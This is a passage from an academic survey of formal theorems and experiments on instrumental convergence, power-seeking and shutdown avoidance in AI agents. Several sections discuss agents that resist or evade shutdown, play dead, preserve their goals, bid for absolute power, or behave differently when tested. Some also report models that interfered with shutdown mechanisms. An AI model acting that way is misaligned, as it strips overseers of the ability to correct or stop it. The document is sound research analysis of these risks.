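|---|---|---|---|---|
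| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Go to C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Shut down |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |

Here n is 1, so the theorem implies that at least as many of these goals favour C as favour shutdown, but two favour shutdown and only one favours C. Swapping the rewards in the last row would produce a goal that gives C a reward of 1, but an agent with that goal would have gone through the door during training. The agent's behaviour in training therefore rules out the goal that makes staying on beyond the door most attractive, but it doesn't rule out either goal that favours shutdown.

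The theorem holds if we also assume that the agent could not have reached the swapped states from any state it visited in training. This assumption is reasonable when a developer tests an agent in entirely separate levels of a game. But it excludes a case of some practical interest, in which the agent could have done something new during training and didn't.

### Whether a learned goal is like a random draw

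The assumption of a uniform draw is much harder to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. If the agent's goal had been a random member of the training-compatible set, its rewards for unvisited states would have been unrelated to what it learned in training, and its behaviour in the new levels would have followed no recognisable pattern. Instead, it ran to the end of the level, as it had before.

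Some of what an agent learns in training evidently carries over from familiar states to new ones, and this could make the agent more or less likely to avoid shutdown. An agent whose goal is still to reach the end of the level has a reason to stay on until it gets there. One that has learned to follow instructions may also follow an instruction to shut down. Thorstad's claim that advanced systems would learn values reasonably well is about this kind of carry-over, which the uniform draw excludes.

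The weaker claim that good performance in training doesn't determine what happens elsewhere has better support. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines systems that learn a reward function from data and then optimise it. A learned reward function can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, which means the policy earns much less true reward than the best policy would. This happens mainly because optimisation takes the agent to situations that are rare in the data. But the paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. The data therefore restrict behaviour more than the uniform draw suggests, at least when the error is small enough.

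Goals can also go wrong systematically. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. Steps toward shutdown are useful as means, but an agent that confuses reward with value may come to treat them as rewarding in themselves. It then has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them. The agent evades shutdown because of this learning error, not because of the number of alternatives to shutdown.

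The training-compatible set leaves out some possible goals, because a reward function defined only on states can't express a dislike of an action apart from where the action leads. Tarsney points out that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, and so decline to seek it even while maximising expected utility. Under his assumptions, he finds it natural to treat this aversion as just as likely as an attraction to power, but developers might make it more likely by deliberately training for it.

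The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally at N, in a part of the environment it has never seen. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes the result as "analytic, not experimental" and observes that it replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, training compatibility. I think the theorem is best read as showing how little the training rewards alone rule out. It gives no reliable estimate of how many trained agents would avoid shutdown.

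### Shutdown acceptance in a similar setting

Krakovna and Kramár consider a new situation that shares no states with training. Developers more often want to know whether an agent that accepts shutdown in tests will still accept it when conditions change slightly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies this question for two kinds of agent.

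A set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave represents shutdown. One kind of agent has a nearly optimal policy for a known reward function. A policy is within ε of optimal if its value from every state is less than ε below the optimal value. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every such policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, from any starting state.

To compare environments, Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. The distance between states s₁ and s₂ is

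d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [c_R · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T · W(s₁, s₂, a)]

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the smallest average distance, measured with the same d, that probability must move to turn one state's next-state distribution into the other's. Two states are therefore close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either environment to its nearest counterpart in the other.

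The main theorem for nearly optimal agents is that if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, there is some δ such that every environment closer to it than δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from them. This stability is plausible because states that are close in the metric have nearly equal optimal values, so a small change can't turn a clearly bad policy into a nearly optimal one.

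Without isolation, an agent can "play dead". Suppose the shutdown state has reward 0, and another state has reward 0.001 and gives the agent a 0.1% chance of escaping at each step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the two states are at most about 0.01 apart. An agent in the second state would look switched off for an average of 1,000 steps before leaving. Gunter and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes of this sort can produce an environment in which no nearly optimal policy ever reaches the safe state. They compare this to digital organisms that played dead in computational evolution experiments.

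The construction reroutes every path to the real shutdown state so that it ends in an imitation instead, which means no policy, good or bad, can reach the real one. But if both were reachable, an optimal agent would still choose the imitation, because a small chance of future reward is worth more than none.

The definition of safety is also weak. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step satisfies it with N equal to a million, whatever it does in the meantime. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an agent may resist shutdown for a while before accepting it. They also warn that δ may be too small to be useful. In the worst case, the time needed to compute the distance grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the size of both environments makes the computation take more than 32 times as long.

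### Stability for language models

The other kind of agent has a fixed policy and needs no reward function. Gunter and colleagues have language models in mind. A state consists mainly of an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents its input internally, and an action is the next piece of text. They prove that small changes to the embeddings and transitions can't make the probability of eventual shutdown drop suddenly. For small enough changes, the drop is less than the size of the change multiplied by

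(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of safe states)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent may still shut down. It is close to 1 when shutdown tends to take a long time. If there is one safe state and one other state, from which the agent shuts down with probability 10% per step, λ is 0.9 and the factor is 110. A change of size 0.001 could then lower the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11. If the agent instead shuts down with probability 1% per step, the factor is 10,100 and the bound for the same change is above 1, so it doesn't limit how far the probability of shutdown could fall.

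For a real language model, the bound is probably even weaker, by a wide margin, because the size of a change grows with the number of states. Gunter and colleagues identify a problem that I find more troubling. A more capable model can better tell a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart. The guarantee therefore weakens as the model becomes more capable, although developers can detect this by measuring the distance between the embeddings.

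### Turner's note on his own post

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the original theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He explained that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and referred readers to his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

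The essay distinguishes the reward that trains an agent from what the agent pursues. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and moving toward it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. But it was not thinking about the button when it earned its rewards, so training never strengthened a tendency to press it. Turner expects such a robot to care about putting trash away and not primarily about reward.

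Turner argues that training can select agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it, as evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without making that their aim. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the goal that gives reward is the only red object in training, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward.

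Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that some algorithms converge to an optimal policy for their reward function. Turner replies that these guarantees require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In a later note, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. He also said he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. This gap is substantial because a model trained on text about reward may already reason about reward, and further training could strengthen that reasoning.

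If Turner is right, we can't take the share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal as the share of training runs that produce an agent that avoids it. He objects to identifying an agent's goals with the reward functions used in training. His argument doesn't affect the mathematics, and he still accepts instrumental convergence. In the same essay, he argues that the robot will avoid pressing its own reward button because pressing it would change the robot's values so that it put away less trash, and he says that similar reasoning holds for most goals by instrumental convergence. Krakovna and Kramár had already distinguished an agent's goal from its training reward, but they still assumed that the goal is some reward function.

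### Training as the decision rule

Turner also says in his note that the later work on retargetability treats reward functions more realistically. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, he and Tadepalli describe the training process as retargetable and the policy it produces as power-seeking. In this account, the reward function is only an input to training, and the agent doesn't have to maximise reward or even represent it.

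The earlier choice between a pen and a box of three items shows how this can work. Suppose a policy gives each item a score and takes it with probability proportional to e^score. The four scores start equal. A policy-gradient update changes each score in proportion to the item's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a step size of 4, the expected first update changes the items' probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, respectively.

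These are exactly the probabilities of Boltzmann choice at temperature 1, which favours the box in 18 of the 24 permutations. The policy is just four scores, and nothing in it refers to reward. The counting argument still applies because swapping the rewards swaps the habits that training produces.

However, the result depends on where training starts. If the policy initially takes the pen with probability 0.94 and each other item with probability 0.02, the same update leaves the pen as the most likely choice in all 24 permutations. Even when the pen has the lowest reward, the policy takes it about 90% of the time. Many more updates would change this. A language model also has strong tendencies before reinforcement learning begins, so whether permuting rewards would change its behaviour depends on how long and how thoroughly the developer trains it.

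The reply to Turner's criticism succeeds logically because the later theorem doesn't assume a reward maximiser, but it leaves an empirical question about each training process. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. They speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

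### Experiments on shutdown

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, which found that larger language models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals. Models with more training on human feedback also expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. In a 2026 study, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave tool-using models an unfinished task in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task.

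The steering paper describes an experiment in which a small model had to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The experimenters altered the model's internal activity to see whether they could shift its choices toward STOP without affecting its answers on other tasks. They caution that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model has a motive or intention to preserve itself.

The study with unfinished tasks fits the informal argument best, because a model that is off can't finish its task. But such a result doesn't test the theorems about POWER or retargetability, because it shows only what particular models did with the goals and habits they already had. A model might also interfere with shutdown because its training rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that it gave the shutdown mechanism little weight. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental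 convergence supports the claim that resistance to shutdown will be catastrophic only with substantial further assumptions, and that the experimental case for the claim needs substantially more evidence.

A direct test would keep the environment and the training method fixed and permute the rewards. With three ordinary outcomes and shutdown, each with a different reward, an orbit contains 24 reward functions. An experimenter could train one agent on each and count how many avoid shutdown. If the training process is 3-retargetable away from shutdown, at least three times as many agents should favour the other outcomes as favour shutdown. If the ratio were lower, the process would not be 3-retargetable, even if every agent had earned a high reward.

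## Instrumental convergence in decision trees

Most of the results so far assume an agent that collects reward at every step and adds it up over an infinite future. Many goals don't have that form. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that has to fetch one coffee needs to survive only until it has done so. The agent's user cares about how the errand ends, not about the total reward collected along the way.

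Tarsney sees two limitations in the earlier theorems. They assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or that training pushed it to do so, and they make substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals and situations, so these theorems give it only limited support.

A decision tree assumes less than a Markov decision process. It branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. That number can depend on anything the outcome describes, so it doesn't have to be a sum of rewards over time. But the modeler still has to decide whether two paths lead to the same outcome, and much of the disagreement below comes from that decision.

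### Resources in separate regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an earlier model without rewards over time. Its universe is divided into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and it can allocate resources to a region to make more actions available there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, so delay alone does not reduce it.

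Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what an agent will do in a region whose state it doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can take a series of actions there that produce more resources than they use, and these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any resources from the region. They prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

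Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. In one case, there are two regions of two bits each, and the agent cares only about the second. The first region starts as 11 and the second as 00. If the agent leaves the first region alone, the best it can do is burn one bit of the second region and flip the other to 1. If it burns both bits of the first region, it has enough energy to turn the second into 11.

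Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that no region is left alone, whatever the agent values. This is slightly too strong even in their own example. If a region already consists entirely of 1s and counts more than every other region, the agent does best to leave it alone.

They use the model to argue against claims that powerful AI systems would ignore people or find it best to trade with them. In the model, the agent trades only when trade yields more than taking the resources by other means. They acknowledge that the agent is more or less omniscient and is not part of its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. The theorems give conditions on a utility function but don't measure how many utility functions meet them, so the phrase "a wide range of final goals" remains as vague as it was in Bostrom's paper.

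### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow measures the range of goals with a probability distribution. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown and represents them by a number for each possible world, meaning each way things might turn out. The numbers are random, with three constraints:

- Every world has the same expected number, μ.
- The distribution for each world is symmetric around μ, so a number that is x above μ is as likely as one that is x below.
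- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

The second constraint excludes skewed distributions, which in an earlier example made a single reward either more likely or less likely to exceed the average of two others. Gallow proves that without such distributions, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one.

This result doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because it only compares one fully specified act with another. Any two plans can be evenly matched even if most of the best plans begin with the same step. Gallow then looks for such patterns and finds three biases.

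The first is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Here he adds the assumption that the numbers come independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act A is then also normally distributed around μ, with standard deviation

σ · √(sum over worlds W of P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent chooses A. The square root is 1 when A leads to a single world with certainty, and it shrinks as A spreads its probability over more worlds. An act with widely spread expected utility is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

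For example, suppose the agent can choose a guaranteed outcome, a coin flip between two other outcomes, or a lottery with equal chances of four more. The guaranteed outcome is best with probability 0.38, the coin flip with probability 0.33 and the lottery with probability 0.29. Gallow gives the same percentages for a three-act illustration. He also proves that each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or a quarter for three acts, which limits the effect.

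This calculation assumes what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, in which two different acts can't lead to the same world, because a complete description of a world includes what the agent did. In a small-world decision, different acts can lead to the same world. Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents may care about their own actions. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to interrupt its calculations to gather resources. The drawback of this choice appeared in the example of the screen and the two buttons, where the tendency to keep the screen connected disappeared once utility depended on every button press.

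Gallow's second bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, in a game that offers a different prize each day, the agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes and identically distributed desires, the first prize is the best with probability 1/5, so waiting is the better first move with probability 4/5.

He derives this bias for two kinds of agent. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans in this game begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and works backwards, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other prizes.

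The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent will soon choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps them, it can get whichever of a and b it now prefers. Gallow shows that keeping them is better more than half the time, even if the agent also cares about the change itself. With identically distributed desires, the probability is 2/3, because the agent can reach two of the three possible worlds by keeping them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the broader claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

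### Why Gallow denies that these biases amount to power-seeking

Gallow distinguishes whether power or resources would help an agent from whether the agent would rationally pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* draws the same distinction. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. The usual reply is that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

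None of the three biases is straightforwardly a bias towards power. Better technology or cognition may make the future harder for the agent to predict, and the first bias would then count against them. Having more choices is also different from staying alive. Gallow illustrates this with an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so the bias towards more choices makes the agent likely to play.

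If there is only one round, the safe option and roulette are equally likely to be best. If the agent can play a second round after surviving the first, the probability that starting to play is best rises to about 0.64, given independent, normally distributed desires. The agent's desires more often favour roulette here because the safe option leaves it alive with nothing further to decide, so the bias isn't an aversion to death as such. Normally an agent that stays alive keeps its later choices, and the same bias then favours survival.

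The biases can also conflict, because an early move that allows many later choices may lead to less predictable results. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. But his results do give an answer when one first move leaves only a single plan. That plan can't be best more than half the time, because it has only an even chance against any one of its rivals, so the move that leaves more choices is always at least as likely to be right.

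When both moves leave several plans open, either bias can be stronger. Suppose one move offers two certain outcomes and the other offers three plans. If the three plans also have certain outcomes, the first move is better with probability 2/5. If each plan is an even lottery over a huge number of outcomes, all three have expected utilities close to μ. The first move is then better whenever either of its outcomes has utility above μ, which has a probability of nearly 3/4.

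Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The negative part of his conclusion rests on a model that assumes very little. The model doesn't represent resources, so it could hardly have produced a bias towards them. The results show that random desires and instrumental rationality aren't enough to predict resource-seeking without a description of what resources do in the decisions the agent will face.

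### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney assumes the same ignorance about the agent's goals but wants a notion of power that supports positive results. He takes any finite set of at least three outcomes and considers every finite decision tree that ends in them.

A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice in the tree, possibly at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, a list of probabilities for the outcomes. L(t) is the set of all lotteries available at the start of a tree t. An agent that maximises expected utility values t at the expected utility of the best lottery in L(t), so it can compare two branches by comparing their sets of lotteries.

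Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution with three properties:

- It is symmetric: rearranging which outcomes get which utilities doesn't change the probability.
- It is regular: every region of the space of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

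The first property is the exchangeability discussed in connection with IID reward. The second means that no kind of goal is ruled out in advance, and the third means that the agent has some goal. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or symmetric around their mean. His "random agent" maximises a randomly generated utility function and chooses at random between equally good options.

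Suppose such an agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a subtree that ranks higher in some ordering. The ordering is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties and every pair of subtrees that the ordering ranks.

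### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. The simplest way for one range to be wider than another is to contain it. Under the definition he calls inclusion, a subtree t gives more power than t′ if L(t) contains every lottery in L(t′) and at least one more.

His first proposition is that inclusion is strictly convergent but not absolutely so. The agent can never do worse in t, since it can copy anything it would do in t′. It sometimes does strictly better because some lottery l is available only in t. Agents can randomise, so the set L(t′) is convex, and by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a flat boundary with l on one side and all of L(t′) on the other. This boundary corresponds to a utility function that ranks l above everything in L(t′). Slightly different utility functions do the same, and by regularity they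 have positive probability. For the remaining utility functions, the agent either prefers t as well or is indifferent and picks at random.

Those ties prevent absolute convergence. If t offers a choice between o₁ and o₂ while t′ offers only o₁, an agent that prefers o₁ is indifferent between t and t′. With uniform IID utilities, an agent chooses t with probability 3/4.

A stricter definition, interiority, removes the ties. Under it, t gives more power than t′ if L(t′) lies inside L(t) without touching its edges. An agent in t can then start from any lottery in t′ and move at least a little probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose t′ gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while t lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The agent can then make its favourite outcome more likely in t than in t′, whichever outcome that is.

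Tarsney's second proposition is that interiority is absolutely convergent. If an agent doesn't value all outcomes equally, it can improve the best lottery available in t′ by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the improved lottery is still available in t. So t is strictly better than t′ for every agent with a non-uniform utility function.

These agents will also give something up to reach t. If the three outcomes have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, then t′ is worth 0.5 and t is worth 0.625. The agent would accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome to reach t instead of t′.

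Tarsney uses inclusion to recover some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available because it can't act. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives at least as much power as death. Free information can't shrink the set of lotteries either, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. Money or energy may increase power in the sense of interiority if they help with every end, though he admits that this is quite idealised.

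Gallow's results seem to conflict with Tarsney's mainly because the two differ over what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney's argument about survival requires that being dead and being alive but inactive can lead to the same outcomes. In a grand-world decision they can't, because the outcome includes what the agent did. Two actions then never share a lottery, so they can't be ranked by inclusion or interiority.

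Even with shared outcomes, the two relations rarely apply. As Tarsney acknowledges, most real choices, like the one between the two rooms, give up some possibilities to gain others.

### Permuted inclusion

To compare such options, Tarsney rearranges the outcomes. By permuted inclusion, t gives at least as much power as t′ if some permutation of the outcomes turns every lottery in L(t′) into one in L(t). This is his counterpart to "contains a copy". He claims that it is weakly convergent, and shows with an example that it isn't strictly convergent:

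| First move | Lottery | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | The only one | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down | First choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down | Second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping o₁ and o₂ turns the upper lottery into the first lottery available below. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives strictly more power. But o₃ has probability 1/6 in every lottery, so the best move depends only on whether the agent prefers o₁ or o₂. An agent that prefers o₁ does best by going up, and one that prefers o₂ does best by going down and taking the second lottery. The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so each move is optimal with probability 1/2.

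The example also conflicts with Theorem 6.13, Turner and colleagues' result about average reward. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are states where the agent stays for good, the second choice below is a non-dominated long-run distribution that isn't a copy of the upper one. The condition given earlier then implies that the tendency to go down is strict, but the two moves tie in every orbit. So the condition isn't sufficient when chance decides where the agent ends up.

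Tarsney's claim of weak convergence also has a gap. He allows any permutation, whereas Turner and colleagues allow only those that swap outcomes in pairs. The earlier example with states U and V, which showed why they need this restriction, applies here too. Cycling the three outcomes turns either state's lottery into the other's, so by his definition U and V give equal power. But if a randomly chosen outcome nearly always has utility 1 and the other two have utility 0, a random agent chooses U about two thirds of the time.

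The proof works if the definition allows only pairwise swaps. But two such swaps in a row can produce a longer cycle, which the definition doesn't allow. Subtree A might therefore give at least as much power as subtree B, and B at least as much as subtree C, even though the definition doesn't rank A against C.

Tarsney's fourth definition, permuted interiority, requires that a permuted copy of L(t′) lie inside L(t) and away from its edges. He proves that it is strictly but not absolutely convergent. His proof relies on the weak result, so it needs the same restriction. For example, suppose t′ gives o₁ a probability of 60% and the other two outcomes 20% each. In t, o₂ starts with the 60%, and the agent can move five percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that values only o₁ prefers t′, so convergence isn't absolute. But an agent that likes o₁ only slightly more than o₂ prefers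 t, where it can make o₃ less or more likely, depending on o₃'s utility. With uniform IID utilities, t is better with probability 13/24, or about 54%.

### Why no convergent ordering ranks every option

All four definitions leave many pairs of subtrees unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be convergent for every randomly generated utility function. This includes rankings that measure each tree's power with a number, such as the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets.

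His proof uses two branches, shown here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

| Utilities | Worth of eliminating one outcome | Worth of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes 1, one outcome 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
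| One outcome 1, three outcomes 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent with utilities like those in the first row mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent with utilities like those in the second row wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome. A symmetric distribution can concentrate almost entirely on either kind of utilities and still satisfy regularity. The agent then almost certainly chooses the first branch under one distribution and the second branch under the other. So for any complete ranking of the branches, including one that ranks them equally, some distribution contradicts it.

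The suggested measure gives the two branches the same score. The branches are also tied under uniform IID utilities, where each has an average value of 0.6 and is the better one half of the time. So even if we have no idea which outcomes the agent prefers, we need to know something about the shape of the utility distribution to predict its choice.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so ranking positions by inclusion puts this one above every other. Expected utilities change gradually as the set of available lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

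A small calculation shows how this helps with prediction. Suppose there are three outcomes and an agent without power gets each with probability 1/3. It can make a bid for absolute power that succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves it with its worst outcome. Its utilities are scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. The expected utility of bidding is then p, and that of not bidding is (1 + m)/3.

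If the chance p of gaining absolute power is above 2/3, every agent that maximises expected utility and has a non-uniform utility function makes the bid, whatever the distribution of goals. If p is below 1/3, none does. Between these values, whether an agent bids depends on m. With uniform IID utilities, the share of agents that bid is 3p − 1, which is 20% when p is 0.4 and 80% when p is 0.6.

The thresholds also depend on what the agent can get without bidding. If it can get its favourite outcome with probability 80% without a bid, and each of the others with 10%, then no agent bids when p is below 0.8. Tarsney argues that, in general, absolute power tempts most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking power are very large. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute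 power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet private life. He leaves estimating realistic downsides and distributions of utility to future work.

### Comparison with POWER

Tarsney names the paper by Turner and colleagues as the closest precedent for his positive results. The main differences are these:

| | POWER | Tarsney's orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A finite set of states and an endless path through them | A finite tree that ends in an outcome |
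| Goal | A reward for each state, discounted and added up | A utility for each final outcome |
| Power | Optimal value, averaged over goals | The set of available lotteries |
| Role of the distribution over goals | Helps determine how much power a state has | Affects only which choice is likely |
| Coverage | Ranks any two states once the distribution and γ are fixed | Leaves many pairs unranked |
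| Different results compared by | Swapping states in pairs | Permuting outcomes |
| Prediction of choices | Uses a separate quantity, optimality probability | Uses the probability that a random agent chooses a branch |

The two approaches define "most goals" in nearly the same way. A symmetric distribution gives equal weight to all members of an orbit, so an ordering is weakly convergent exactly when most utility functions, in Turner and colleagues' sense, favour the higher-ranked branch. This equal weighting is a weakness of both approaches.

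POWER avoids incompleteness by taking one distribution over goals as given, which lets it assign every state a number. Tarsney requires orderings that hold for every distribution he allows, so his orderings leave some options unranked relative to each other. An average can also favour one move over another that is just as likely to be best. In the example with the upper and lower lotteries, the two moves are equally likely to be best, but under uniform IID utilities the average worth of going down is 19/36, against 1/2 for going up. An average in the style of POWER therefore favours going down.

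The treatment of time can even reverse a prediction. In a tree version of the Fork environment, with the final outcomes N, Y and Z, going to N gives more power by inclusion because it keeps all three outcomes available, while going to E leaves only Y and Z. With uniform IID utilities, a random agent goes to N with probability 2/3, if it chooses its move by coin flip when Y or Z is best. For a discounting agent with γ close to 1, the probability was only 1/3, because going through N delays reaching Y or Z.

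One could add the delay to the tree by treating an early Y and a late Y as separate outcomes. But symmetry then rules out assuming that the late Y is usually a little worse. With five IID utilities, the agent would go to N with probability 3/5, since three of the five outcomes are reachable from there. Discounted rewards are a special assumption about goals, as Tarsney objects, but in this case the choice depends on the information they add.

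## POWER when there are several agents

Turner and colleagues did not prove their conjecture that farsighted agents gather resources at other agents' expense. A Markov decision process has only one agent. Finding out whether one agent's gain is another's loss requires measuring POWER for both.

### Games in which players have different possible goals

Jacob Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner supervised, extended POWER to games with several players. In his example of a team project, your POWER is highest if your colleagues all carry out your instructions and lowest if they all sabotage you. Usually they have goals of their own, so Stavrianos measures a player's POWER relative to the strategies the others are following.

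The setting is a Bayesian game, which has a single round:

1. Each player receives a type, which determines the player's goal. Everyone knows the probabilities of the types.
2. All players choose their actions independently.
3. Each player gets a reward that depends on that player's own type and on everyone's actions.

A strategy specifies how a player acts for each type, possibly at random. Given the strategies of all players,

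POWER of player i = E[max over actions a of f(t, a)]

Here f(t, a) is the reward that player i expects from action a when i's type is t, and E averages over i's types. As in the single-agent case, POWER is average optimal value, but it depends on the other players' strategies instead of the state. A player's own strategy doesn't affect their POWER, because POWER measures what they could get with the best reply.

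Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the sum of the players' POWER is at least c. It equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof uses the fact that a player's best reply earns at least as much as their actual strategy, and the rewards from the actual strategies add up to c. If a player isn't playing a best reply, their POWER is higher than the reward they actually get, so the sum exceeds c.

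For example, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. A random draw, which both see, decides which player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player therefore has two possible goals. The winner gets 1, so c is 1.

| Strategies | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann chooses at random, Ben always chooses heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
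| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, either player could win every time by exploiting the other's predictability. Two chess beginners are in a similar position, since each could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes. When Ann becomes unpredictable, she halves Ben's POWER without increasing her own.

Stavrianos suggests that the players' total POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve, though he adds that this needs more work. Some improvements raise the total. Suppose Ann chooses at random and Ben chooses heads 60% of the time, which gives a total of 1.1. Ann can raise her chance of winning from 50% to 60% by always choosing heads when she wants a match and tails when she doesn't. But Ben can then beat her every time, so his POWER rises to 1 and the total to 1.6. The theorem only guarantees that the total is lowest at an equilibrium.

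Stavrianos also concludes from the result that gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense, a broader principle he calls power-scarcity. The theorem only partly supports this. In any two-player constant-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected reward, so players already at an equilibrium can gain POWER only by moving to a different game. The definition covers a single round and doesn't describe how they would do that. He planned to extend it to games with many steps.

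### Opposed goals and shared goals

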